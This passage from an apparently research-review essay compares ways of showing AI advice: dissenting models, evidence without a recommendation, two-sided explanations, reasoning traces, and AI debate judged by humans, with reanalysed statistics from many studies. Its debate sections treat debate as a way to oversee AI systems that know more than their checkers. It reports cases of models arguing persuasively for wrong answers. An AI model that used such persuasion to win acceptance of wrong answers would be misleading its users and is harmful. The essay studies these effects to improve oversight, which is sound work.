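They tested this with 178 people, who judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers used only reviews on which the two models disagreed. The first model was wrong on 8 of the 20, though it was right on 87% of reviews in general. All four groups saw the first model's predictions. The first group saw nothing else. The second also saw the words that supported each prediction, highlighted by LIME. The third saw these highlights plus the second model's opposite prediction and its supporting words. The fourth saw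 the words for and against the first model's prediction, but nothing from the second model.

People who saw the dissenting explanation accepted fewer wrong predictions than those who saw only the supporting words (p < 0.001) and those who saw one model's words for both sides (p = 0.009). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers argue that accuracy would have fallen if people had merely become more suspicious of every prediction.

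This argument is weak because the first model was right on only 60% of these reviews, and greater suspicion hardly changes accuracy when the AI is wrong nearly as often as it is right. If people's acceptance rates for correct and wrong predictions had both fallen by ten points, their accuracy would have fallen by only two points. With about 45 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed such a small drop.

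Greater suspicion seems likely, based on results from another 45 people who judged the same reviews without AI. They were right 61% of the time, about as often as the groups with AI. The researchers also measured how much people agreed with the first model, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.12 for people without AI, about the same for those who saw dissenting explanations, and 0.34 for those who saw only supporting words. The second model seems to have largely cancelled the influence of the first. This did no harm on reviews where the first model was right only 60% of the time, but it would if the model were much more accurate than the user.

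The experiment also can't separate the effect of the second model's highlighted words from that of its verdict, because no group saw the verdict alone. Learning that another model disagreed may have been enough for some participants. A few said they followed whichever model had highlighted more words, although the number of highlighted words is a poor guide to whether a review is genuine.

Another limitation is that two models often make the same mistake. When Reingold and colleagues trained further models on these reviews, each one corrected only about 28% to 40% of the first model's errors, so the rest would have come with no dissent. The researchers could force disagreement by training a new model to give the opposite answer in a particular case, which worked 99% of the time with a small training set. But if a system can produce dissent for every answer, dissent no longer suggests that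 the answer is wrong, and the user has to judge the arguments.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that systems should often leave out the recommendation. He calls contrastive explanation persuasive because it gives the case for the recommended option and against the others. His alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each answer and lets the user decide which answers to examine.

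In his example, a doctor has to choose between seven diagnoses for a skin lesion. The system highlights the three most likely, and the doctor selects one, basal cell carcinoma. The lesion's colour, position on the back and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. The doctor can then look at melanoma in the same way before making a decision.

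Miller observes that people often pay little attention to explanations of a recommendation. He thinks a recommendation makes them fixate on one option and takes away their control over which others to consider. It also means that a doctor, for example, has to work out whether the AI's reasoning is sound as well as what is wrong with the patient.

Miller also draws on research showing that experts making decisions tend to use intuition to narrow the options to a few, then look for evidence for and against each. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The most successful trainees quickly formed a hypothesis, then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI is meant to support that kind of testing.

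Miller recommends it for fairly high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. The AI still influences the decision, because it selects the evidence and may hide options it rates as unlikely. If the right diagnosis isn't among the three it highlights, the doctor may never consider it.

### Three tests of evaluative AI

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. Each person saw 12 houses, and the AI was wrong about half of them. The system measured how strongly each feature of a house, such as its age, supported each price:

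weight of evidence = log(probability of the feature if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the feature if it is false)

If 60% of high-priced houses are well built but only 20% of other houses are, good construction is three times as likely in a high-priced house. Its weight is the logarithm of three, which is positive, so good construction supports the hypothesis that the house is high-priced. A negative weight counts against the hypothesis, and a weight of zero makes no difference.

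One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence about it. The second saw the same evidence but was not told the recommendation or which price the evidence was about. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation. The values of d′ and c in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Shown to the user | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong | d′ | c | Total minutes |
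|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 0.28 | −0.78 | 17.9 |
| Evidence for a hidden recommendation | 58.8% | 54.2% | 0.12 | −0.16 | 18.6 |
| Evidence for all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% | 0.61 | −0.39 | 18.1 |

Seeing the evidence for all three prices reduced agreement with the AI by about 21 points when it was wrong and 7 points when it was right. This raised d′ by 0.33 compared with the ordinary recommendation, with a standard error of about 0.11 if we treat every judgment as independent. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance. People took no measurable extra time, and they also estimated the likelihood of each price slightly better.

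However, two of the groups never saw the AI's answer, so their figures measure how often they happened to agree with it, not how well they detected its errors. The study also had no group without AI, so we don't know how well people would have done from the description of the house alone.

A separate group of 95 people explained their choices in writing. When shown evidence for all three prices, some noticed that two prices had similar support and treated the decision as uncertain. But when the evidence pointed clearly to the wrong price, it misled people. Participants all chose "medium" for one high-priced house, where all the evidence about "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high".

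*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In it, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four workers earned more than the median income. The evaluative AI group could click to see evidence for and against, while other groups saw a recommendation, evidence, both or neither.

The study scored estimates by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The average was 0.230 with evaluative AI, 0.200 with no help and 0.173 with only a recommendation. The differences among the five groups were not significant overall (p = 0.154). The gap between evaluative AI and the recommendation alone is about three standard errors, so evaluative AI may have made estimates worse. However, these were the worst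 and best of five groups, and some large gap was likely to appear by chance.

Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened the evidence for every worker. Miller had acknowledged that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. The evidence may also have been less useful than in the house experiment because there were only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other.

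In the newest test, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a suggested theme was present. GPT-4 provided the AI's help, which was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, people who saw recommendations, and people who had no AI.

Benk and Miller also calculated d′ and c, but for telling real themes from false ones, not correct AI answers from wrong ones. d′ did not differ significantly. Recommendations lowered c, meaning people needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present. Without a recommendation, c stayed close to its value for people with no AI. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their c was no different.

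The paper calls the lower threshold a "hidden bias". It could matter a great deal to a forensic analyst, who might accuse an innocent person because of a false match. In the word task, however, people without AI were very cautious, with a c of about 1.16, and recommendations brought them slightly closer to neutral. Keeping people's original threshold is an advantage only if that threshold suits the decision.

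### Does it cost users more work?

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) raises the objection that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Miller largely concedes this. A recommendation tells people which option to concentrate on, while evaluative AI requires them to examine several. He suggests limiting the work by showing only the most likely options and the most important evidence.

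The extra time seems to come mainly from reading evidence. Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds per decision without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds with only a recommendation. In Kornowicz's experiment, evaluative AI took about ten seconds longer than a recommendation alone, but about five seconds less than a recommendation with all the evidence shown. Le and colleagues found no difference in time, but their comparison group also had evidence to read. Taking longer doesn't necessarily mean more effort, since Kornowicz found no significant difference in how demanding people said the task was.

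For someone who asks a chatbot a factual question, the larger drawback may be that they no longer get an answer. A doctor knows enough to weigh evidence about three diagnoses, but someone who knows nothing about gorilla hair would have to choose between "yes" and "no" using evidence they can't judge, and may pick the side with more of it.

Evaluative AI also doesn't by itself make the evidence reliable. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose building it on computational argumentation, which represents arguments in a form that software can evaluate. Models with different sources and styles of reasoning could then weigh the hypotheses together, and users could contest the results. This might help expose misleading evidence like that for the high-priced house, provided at least one model had better information.

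## Arguments for and against the answer

Evaluative AI leaves out the recommendation. A milder change is to keep the AI's answer and show the arguments for and against it. Two-sided explanations are easy to produce because one language model can write both sides. They also target the main weakness of one-sided explanations, which can make a wrong answer look as well supported as a right one.

### When a second argument adds information

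Suppose ChatGPT had argued both sides of the gorilla hair question. One paragraph would give the false hair counts, and the other would explain that the two species have similar hair density and that gorilla hair is only coarser. A reader who knows nothing about the subject would have no reason to prefer either one. The model would also have written objections to a correct answer, so seeing objections makes the reader less confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

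The rice question is a more promising case for two-sided explanations. ChatGPT had assumed the wrong size for a Go board, so an objection that gave the right size would be easy to check and would make the original reasoning look weak. A two-sided explanation is informative only if the argument for the right answer tends to look better than the argument for the wrong one.

A simple model shows how much it could help. Suppose arguments for the truth seem convincing to degree a on average, arguments for an error to degree b, and both vary between questions with a standard deviation of 1. With a one-sided explanation, the reader sees an argument for the truth when the AI is right and an argument for an error when it is wrong. With both sides, the reader can subtract one impression from the other, which gives a − b on average for correct answers and b − a for wrong ones. If the two impressions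 vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of √2, so d′, the measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, is:

one-sided: d′ = a − b

two-sided: d′ = 2(a − b) / √2 ≈ 1.41 × (a − b)

The second argument therefore multiplies any advantage the truth already has. If the truth has no advantage, d′ stays at zero. Hearing both sides makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones if the errors come with better arguments. The second argument also makes every answer look less convincing than it would with a one-sided explanation, so people will accept fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones unless they lower their threshold.

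### The first test with ChatGPT

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested two-sided explanations on claims that other people had written to be hard to judge. Gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in the summer of 2023, generated the explanations based on ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Its one-sided explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. In each of the five conditions, 16 people judged 20 claims each, half of them true.

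In the paper, people who saw one-sided explanations were right about 87% of the claims ChatGPT got right and 35% of the claims it got wrong. With two-sided explanations, the figures were 73% and 56%, and both differences were significant. Because each claim was either true or false, we can also work out from these rates how often people agreed with ChatGPT's verdict.

| Shown with the claim | Agreement when ChatGPT was right | Agreement when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
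|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

Two-sided explanations cut agreement with wrong verdicts by 21 points, but nearly all of the change was in c, the threshold for accepting an answer, rather than in d′, which measures how well users tell right answers from wrong ones. If we treat every judgment as independent, c changed by about four standard errors, while d′ changed by 0.02 with a standard error of 0.25. The experiment showed no sign of better discrimination, though it could have missed a real improvement.

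The two-sided explanations also left out ChatGPT's verdict and showed only two opposing paragraphs, while the one-sided explanations came with the verdict. Hiding the verdict could have reduced agreement by itself, as it seemed to in the experiments on evaluative AI. Si and colleagues didn't test showing the verdict with both arguments, so it is unclear how much of the 21 points came from the argument against.

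Given these rates, two-sided explanations lead to more correct decisions only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. For every 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would prevent about 10 wrong acceptances but cause about 133 wrong rejections.

People needed 1.01 minutes per claim with a one-sided explanation, 2.53 minutes with the passages and 2.7 minutes with both. The paper charts the times for two-sided explanations but doesn't state their average. People who read the passages did slightly better than those who read two-sided explanations when ChatGPT was right, and about as well when it was wrong.

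Participants' comments show that in 41.8% of cases they went with the stronger argument. "The refutation seems more logically sound," one wrote. This worked badly when ChatGPT argued well for the wrong side. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT correctly wrote in the paragraph against the claim that he ranked fifth. But in the paragraph in favour, it repeated that he ranked third and attributed this to Wikipedia, and some participants believed it.

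In another 26.9% of cases, both paragraphs pointed to the same answer. One false claim was that the only verified original sled from *Citizen Kane* had sold for more than $100,000, but even the paragraph supporting it mentioned more than one sled. Sometimes ChatGPT argued for the truth in both paragraphs, despite its instructions. These failures helped readers, but they happened because the model was weak. A newer model that can argue fluently for either side would probably give fewer such clues.

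Later work has confirmed that one-sided explanations can mislead people in this kind of task. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, 70% of the AI's answers were right. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an LLM's explanation scored more than a standard deviation lower than people who saw source material instead. The experiment did not test two-sided explanations.

### Five ways of presenting the same answer

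Palod and colleagues avoided the hidden-verdict problem by showing everyone the AI's answer. Their participants judged DeepSeek R1's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems, and half the answers were correct. Each person judged eight answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, so that differences between conditions wouldn't depend entirely on which problems people got.

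The experiment had five groups of 25 people each. One group saw only the answer. Another saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini in under 250 words. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually show users this kind of summary. The fourth group saw a one-sided explanation, and the fifth saw a two-sided one with up to 250 words for each side. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both types of explanation.

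| Shown with the answer | Acceptance rate for correct answers | Acceptance rate for wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

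The paper concludes that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, but its figures don't support the word "only". The summary also raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The full trace had a slightly higher d′ than the two-sided explanation and the same overall accuracy, 60.4%.

Palod's team acknowledge the tie in accuracy but argue that the trace achieved this accuracy by making people accept answers indiscriminately. But people who saw the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the correct answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. So they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones (a higher d′), and they also had a lower threshold for accepting an answer. If they had kept their d′ but used the two-sided group's threshold,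 they would have accepted about 68% of correct answers and 46% of wrong ones, close to the two-sided group's actual rates.

All of these differences are uncertain. With the two-sided explanation, acceptance of wrong answers dropped from 54.2% to 46.9%, which is only about one standard error. Those rates match 52 and 45 out of 96 judgments, a difference of seven. The two-sided explanation's gain in d′ over the answer alone is 0.38, with a standard error of about 0.25. The paper also reports slightly different acceptance rates in another table, but using those would change each d′ by less than 0.07.

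The evidence still supports a narrower claim. People who saw two-sided explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers of any group, and they weren't just more suspicious, because their threshold for accepting an answer was no stricter than that of people who saw only the answer. The one-sided explanation and the full trace both made people readier to accept answers, so a designer who wants to inform users without also persuading them might prefer the two-sided format.

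The full trace's extra persuasiveness would be useful if the AI were very accurate. Out of every 1,000 answers from an AI that was right 95% of the time, people shown the full trace would accept about 69 more correct answers and about four more wrong ones than people shown the two-sided explanation. The two-sided explanation would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did about 20 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

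### Related evidence since then

No published experiment appears to have repeated Palod's comparison. If the true gain in d′ over showing only the answer is 0.38, a study would need about 90 people per condition, each judging four correct and four wrong answers, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Two-sided explanations scored only 0.10 higher than one-sided ones, and confirming that difference would take about 1,400 people per condition.

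The LSAT results in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* are encouraging for this design because ChatGPT-5's explanations may have commented on every answer choice, which is close to arguing for and against the chosen one. But the study didn't compare these explanations with one-sided ones from the same model.

Showing an alternative without arguments seems to help less. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Of the 122 such questions analysed, the AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing both answers helped people when the AI was right but gave no significant benefit when it was wrong, and people still adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

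Visible disagreement does not automatically make people more careful. It can also arise without anyone asking a model to object. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested interfaces that split AI advice into parts based on different kinds of data, which sometimes pointed to different conclusions. Between the study's first interface and its fourth, acceptance of correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and acceptance of wrong advice rose from 56.2% to 64.6%. d′ rose from 0.31 to 0.38, so the main effect was again on the threshold, with users more willing to accept advice whether it was right or wrong.

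### What readers get from a reasoning trace

The full trace did surprisingly well in Palod's experiment, given that traces are long and people don't like them much. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated R1's traces as the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding of several formats, and found summaries easier to follow.

The difficulty of following a trace may have been informative. Palod's participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and only 35.6% when they didn't. By our calculation from the published rates, about 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with 56% of those with unhelpful ones. An unhelpful trace was therefore a weak sign of an error. A tidy summary would hide some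 of the difficulty, which could explain its lower d′, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

Traces that readers found convincing did very little to help them spot wrong answers. Readers judged only 55.8% of answers correctly in these cases, compared with 66.7% when they found the trace unhelpful. The reverse was true for two-sided explanations, where readers judged 64.0% correctly when they found the explanation helpful and 50.9% when they didn't.

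Larger experiments give less reason to expect a benefit from traces. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, had 559 people solve ten logic problems like those in the LSAT. Some saw only the AI's answer, some saw the full trace before the answer, and some saw a summary beside it. Summaries made people trust the system more and enjoy using it more, but did not improve their performance. With an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that produced long traces, people who saw the full trace did worse than those who saw only the answer.

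Participants in every group greatly overestimated how well they did. In a further analysis, Fernandes and colleagues linked this to how pleasant people found the interaction, not to how much they trusted the AI. They suggest that text that is easy to process gives people a feeling of understanding. Their results make it risky to recommend traces based on results from 25 people, though they don't directly contradict Palod's, since solving a problem with help is different from judging whether an answer is right.

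In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested a case in which users had a good reason to overrule the AI. Acting as hiring managers, 752 people predicted whether 40 candidates would be hired. They made their own prediction first, then saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro with no reasoning, one line of reasoning, or three that all reached the same conclusion. For the first 20 candidates, both the people and the AI had ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, people also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted most towards the outcome, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it.

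| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, person knows more | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| One line | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Three lines | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Seeing reasoning made people agree with the AI more, even when they knew it lacked the most important fact. They still made good use of the extra rating, but gained less from it. This was partly because following the AI more often had already slightly improved their accuracy on the first 20 candidates, which left less room for a gain. Longer reasoning was no more persuasive than shorter reasoning, so shortening it would not have fixed the problem.

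Chen and colleagues don't report acceptance separately for right and wrong recommendations, so we can't calculate d′. But reasoning that argues only for the recommendation seems to have worked much like a one-sided explanation. By contrast, R1's raw traces often include doubts and checks, such as "But wait", before the answer. A summary that keeps only the successful steps loses those doubts, and a two-sided explanation has to create them afterwards.

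### Readers who already know the answer

Palod's team asked people whether they knew how to solve each problem before showing them the AI's answer. Most participants couldn't solve most of the problems, but the cases where they could are informative. The table gives the share of judgments that were correct.

| Shown with the answer | Said they knew the answer | Thought they might solve it with more time | Said they couldn't solve it |
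|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |

People who thought they knew the answer did best with no explanation and worst with the two-sided one. Some of them may have known the correct answer but abandoned it after reading the arguments against it. However, 61.5% could be as few as 8 judgments out of 13, and some people who claimed to know the answer may not have known it.

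Two-sided explanations worked best for people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. These readers may know enough to compare two arguments but not enough to judge the answer without them. According to the paper's introduction, two-sided explanations also helped most among people who couldn't solve the problem, but in its results this group was slightly more accurate with the full trace. Of the answers this group accepted, 43.9% were wrong with the full trace, compared with 45.9% with two-sided explanations. With one-sided explanations, the group's accuracy was close to chance.

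*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, from MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, describes an experiment on diagnosing skin diseases. Non-experts trusted an LLM's explanations, both right and wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Wrong advice didn't mislead clinicians, who did best when they saw only the prediction. The experiment tested ordinary explanations, but it supports the idea that people who can judge a case themselves benefit least from extra argument.

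### False balance

The main objection to two-sided explanations is that they create doubt about correct answers. A model asked why an answer might be wrong will usually give reasons, even if there are no good ones. News reports create the same false balance when they give a fringe objection as much space as a well-established finding.

In one example from Palod's experiment, the AI had correctly calculated an integral using a symmetry rule. The case against the answer was that the rule "might be misapplied", that someone could get a sign wrong in a later step, and that forgetting a factor of one half would double the result. These were mistakes a person could make on this problem, but none of them appeared in the AI's solution. A reader who notices this can dismiss them, but someone who can't do the calculation sees a list of technical problems about as long as the list of reasons in favour.

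The doubt raised by two-sided explanations did no measurable harm overall. People who saw them accepted more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, though about six points fewer than people who saw one-sided explanations. In Si's experiment, where the two-sided group also wasn't shown the AI's verdict, the drop from one-sided to two-sided explanations was 14 points.

Both experiments used an AI that was wrong often enough to make objections worth reading. If an AI is right 95% of the time, 19 out of 20 objections will be to correct answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reader is convinced by the objections to 60% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones. A convincing objection then raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 5% to only about 10%, so the reader should usually accept the answer anyway. Showing the arguments for and against in columns of equal length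 suggests a chance much closer to 50%.

One remedy is to show objections only when the user seems too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this with people with degrees, who answered science questions, and doctors, who made diagnoses. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and after each problem they rated how much they trusted the AI. GPT-4o wrote one or two hedged reasons why the AI's prediction might be wrong. Some participants always saw these reasons, some never did, and some saw them only when their trust was above 8 out of 10.

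At moments of high trust, the selective version reduced overreliance by 10–23% compared with never showing objections, and improved final accuracy by 8–20%. The sum of overreliance and underreliance also fell, so the improvement did not come only from people trusting the AI less. Showing objections every time helped less. With an overconfident AI that was right 64% of the time, people whose trust was high did worse when they always saw objections than when they never did. The researchers suspect that people stop reading objections closely when every answer comes with one. Each condition had only 20 or 30 people. Few users would want to rate their trust after every answer, so a real product would have to estimate trust another way.

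Another remedy is to improve the objections. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. The criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries people had written to mislead. Participants were asked to find flaws, so the study doesn't show how often a criticism would have turned them against a good summary.

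*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) measured something closer to that risk. Its critics, models similar to ChatGPT, pointed out possible problems in answers. Longer critiques covered more of the real problems but were also more likely to include invented problems and trivial complaints. Palod's prompt required reasons against every answer, so the model could not report that it had found nothing seriously wrong. If the model could output that result, and did so mostly when the answer was right, the absence of an objection would help readers decide whether to accept the answer.

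## Letting two AI systems argue before a human judge

In a two-sided explanation, a single model writes both arguments, and neither includes a rebuttal of the other. In Si's experiment, for example, one paragraph falsely cited Wikipedia, and nothing in the paragraph with Joe Torre's correct rank disputed the citation. In a debate, an opponent could have pointed out that the claim isn't in Wikipedia.

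Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018, mainly as a way to supervise systems that know more than the people checking them. It depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. That seems likely when the truth leaves evidence that an opponent can show, but less likely otherwise.

### How a debate works

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used this procedure:

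1. The researchers take a question with one right and one wrong answer, and assign each answer to a copy of the same model.
2. Both copies write an opening argument of up to 150 words without seeing the other's.
3. Each reads what the other wrote and replies, for three rounds in total.
4. A human judge reads the transcript and states how likely each answer is to be right.

In an interactive version, the judge can also comment or ask questions after each round.

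Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, a method introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). A single consultant argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. The researchers assign the consultant the right answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. Consultancy is similar to a chatbot giving a one-sided explanation, but the chatbot would normally be right more often.

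In a debate, neither answer is marked as the AI's own, so judges have no recommendation to accept or reject, and becoming more suspicious of AI can't raise or lower their accuracy. Their accuracy is therefore a fair measure of how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, unless they have some other reason to favour one side.

### Experiments with a hidden text

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the earliest of these experiments, which used people as debaters and found no benefit. Professional writers argued for the right and wrong answers to questions about short stories, and judges had 90 seconds to look at the story. Quoted passages made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. The researchers suspected this was because the arguments never responded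 to each other.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether judges answered more accurately after reading counter-arguments added by writers. Judges had up to five minutes per judgment. They chose the right answer 72.8% of the time before reading the counter-arguments and 72.2% afterwards. Judges who saw only the story and quotes, without arguments, scored 74.8% both times. When judges had a stronger incentive to skip questions they were unsure about, those with and without arguments both improved slightly on their second attempt, so the counter-arguments again made no clear difference.

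Michael's team hid the story from the judges completely. Most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team, and software marked their quotes as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy (p = 0.04). Consultants defending a wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant, and there was no opponent to reveal it.

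Debate had no such advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotes and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, and judges rejected 87% of its attempts.

Khan and colleagues found that debate between AI systems helped human judges. They used GPT-4-Turbo and had software select the most persuasive of 16 drafts. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, and 60% with no help. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. In tests with AI judges, accuracy rose when debaters were more persuasive but fell when consultants were.

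Khan's judges couldn't see the story, which probably explains much of the difference from Parrish's results. Without it, a judge is close to guessing, so every genuine quote is useful. If one debater quotes selectively, the other can supply the missing sentence from the same text. Khan's team note that without verified quotes, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. Parrish's judges could look at the story themselves, so the arguments had less to add.

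These results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the debaters answering each other. Neither Michael's nor Khan's experiment had human judges who saw both sides' quotes without the arguments. A review in *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a "double consultancy", in which each side makes its case without replying to the other. This was the strongest alternative to debate in the study that introduced it. It is close to a two-sided explanation, so it would be the most useful comparison for choosing between that design and debate. Parrish's second experiment comes closest to making that comparison with people, and it found no benefit from the replies.

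### Debate without a hidden text

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on factual claims, with no source text for the debaters to quote. They report 507 human judgments from five experiments, although the groups in their tables add up to 493. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn.

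The claims covered ten scientific and technological achievements, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Each participant first said whether they thought the achievement existed, then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. The researchers aimed for groups where about half started with the wrong general belief. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, participants in the main comparison chose between the same two statements again. The researchers asked them not to look anything up.

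One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or merely funded research and then lost interest. One debater pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic passenger jet, entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Someone who had heard of Concorde could dismiss this reply, but anyone else would have to decide which debater to believe.

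In the main comparison, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. In two of the other experiments, people also judged the same claim again after a debate, before any group discussion. The last row of the table combines their results with those of the main debate group.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
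|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 | 25 of 157 |

The 16-point gain in the main debate group probably overstates the benefit, because that group started below the 50% expected from guessing and ten points below the consultancy group. Random guessing after the debate would have raised its accuracy by about nine points. Its final score of 57.6% is also consistent with guessing, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%. The consultancy group's final score was nine points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

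But people don't seem to have been guessing. About a third of those who were wrong switched to the right answer after the debate, while about a tenth of those who were right switched away from it. After consultancy, people abandoned right and wrong answers at about the same rate.

The combined debate groups give a better estimate. They started close to 50%, so their gain of about 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 16) can't be a return to chance. Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain because only 80 people tried consultancy. Their change in accuracy was about 13 points lower than that of the debate groups, with a standard error of about 8 points.

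Even after a debate, people were wrong about four times in ten. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among those who began with the wrong general belief, so most of them still chose the wrong statement. Among those who began with the right belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. A separate group of 89 people read a debate about one claim and then judged a related one. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original claim before the debate, but the difference was not significant.

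The choice of topics may also have helped. In all ten, the true position was that the achievement existed, so the honest debater could name a machine, a date or a discovery, while the other debater had to deny that the achievement existed. A reader could have done well by favouring whichever side offered specific examples. That approach would work much less well when the wrong side has the impressive details, as ChatGPT did with its hair counts. The team also wrote the statements without having experts in each field verify them.

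Most of the weaker AI models that Carro's team tested as judges did not benefit from debate as much as human judges did. This matters for projects such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which use a weaker AI's judgments to train a stronger one.

### Voting and confidence

Carro and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if three people had read the same debate and voted. They formed 72 groups from existing answers, so the members never met. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards, or 45.8% and 65.3% with each vote weighted by the person's confidence. Both gains were significant.

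This is close to what arithmetic predicts. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 63% of the time. Voting therefore adds a few percentage points to the accuracy debate achieves, but it requires three readers. In the experiment where people discussed the debate before answering again, discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

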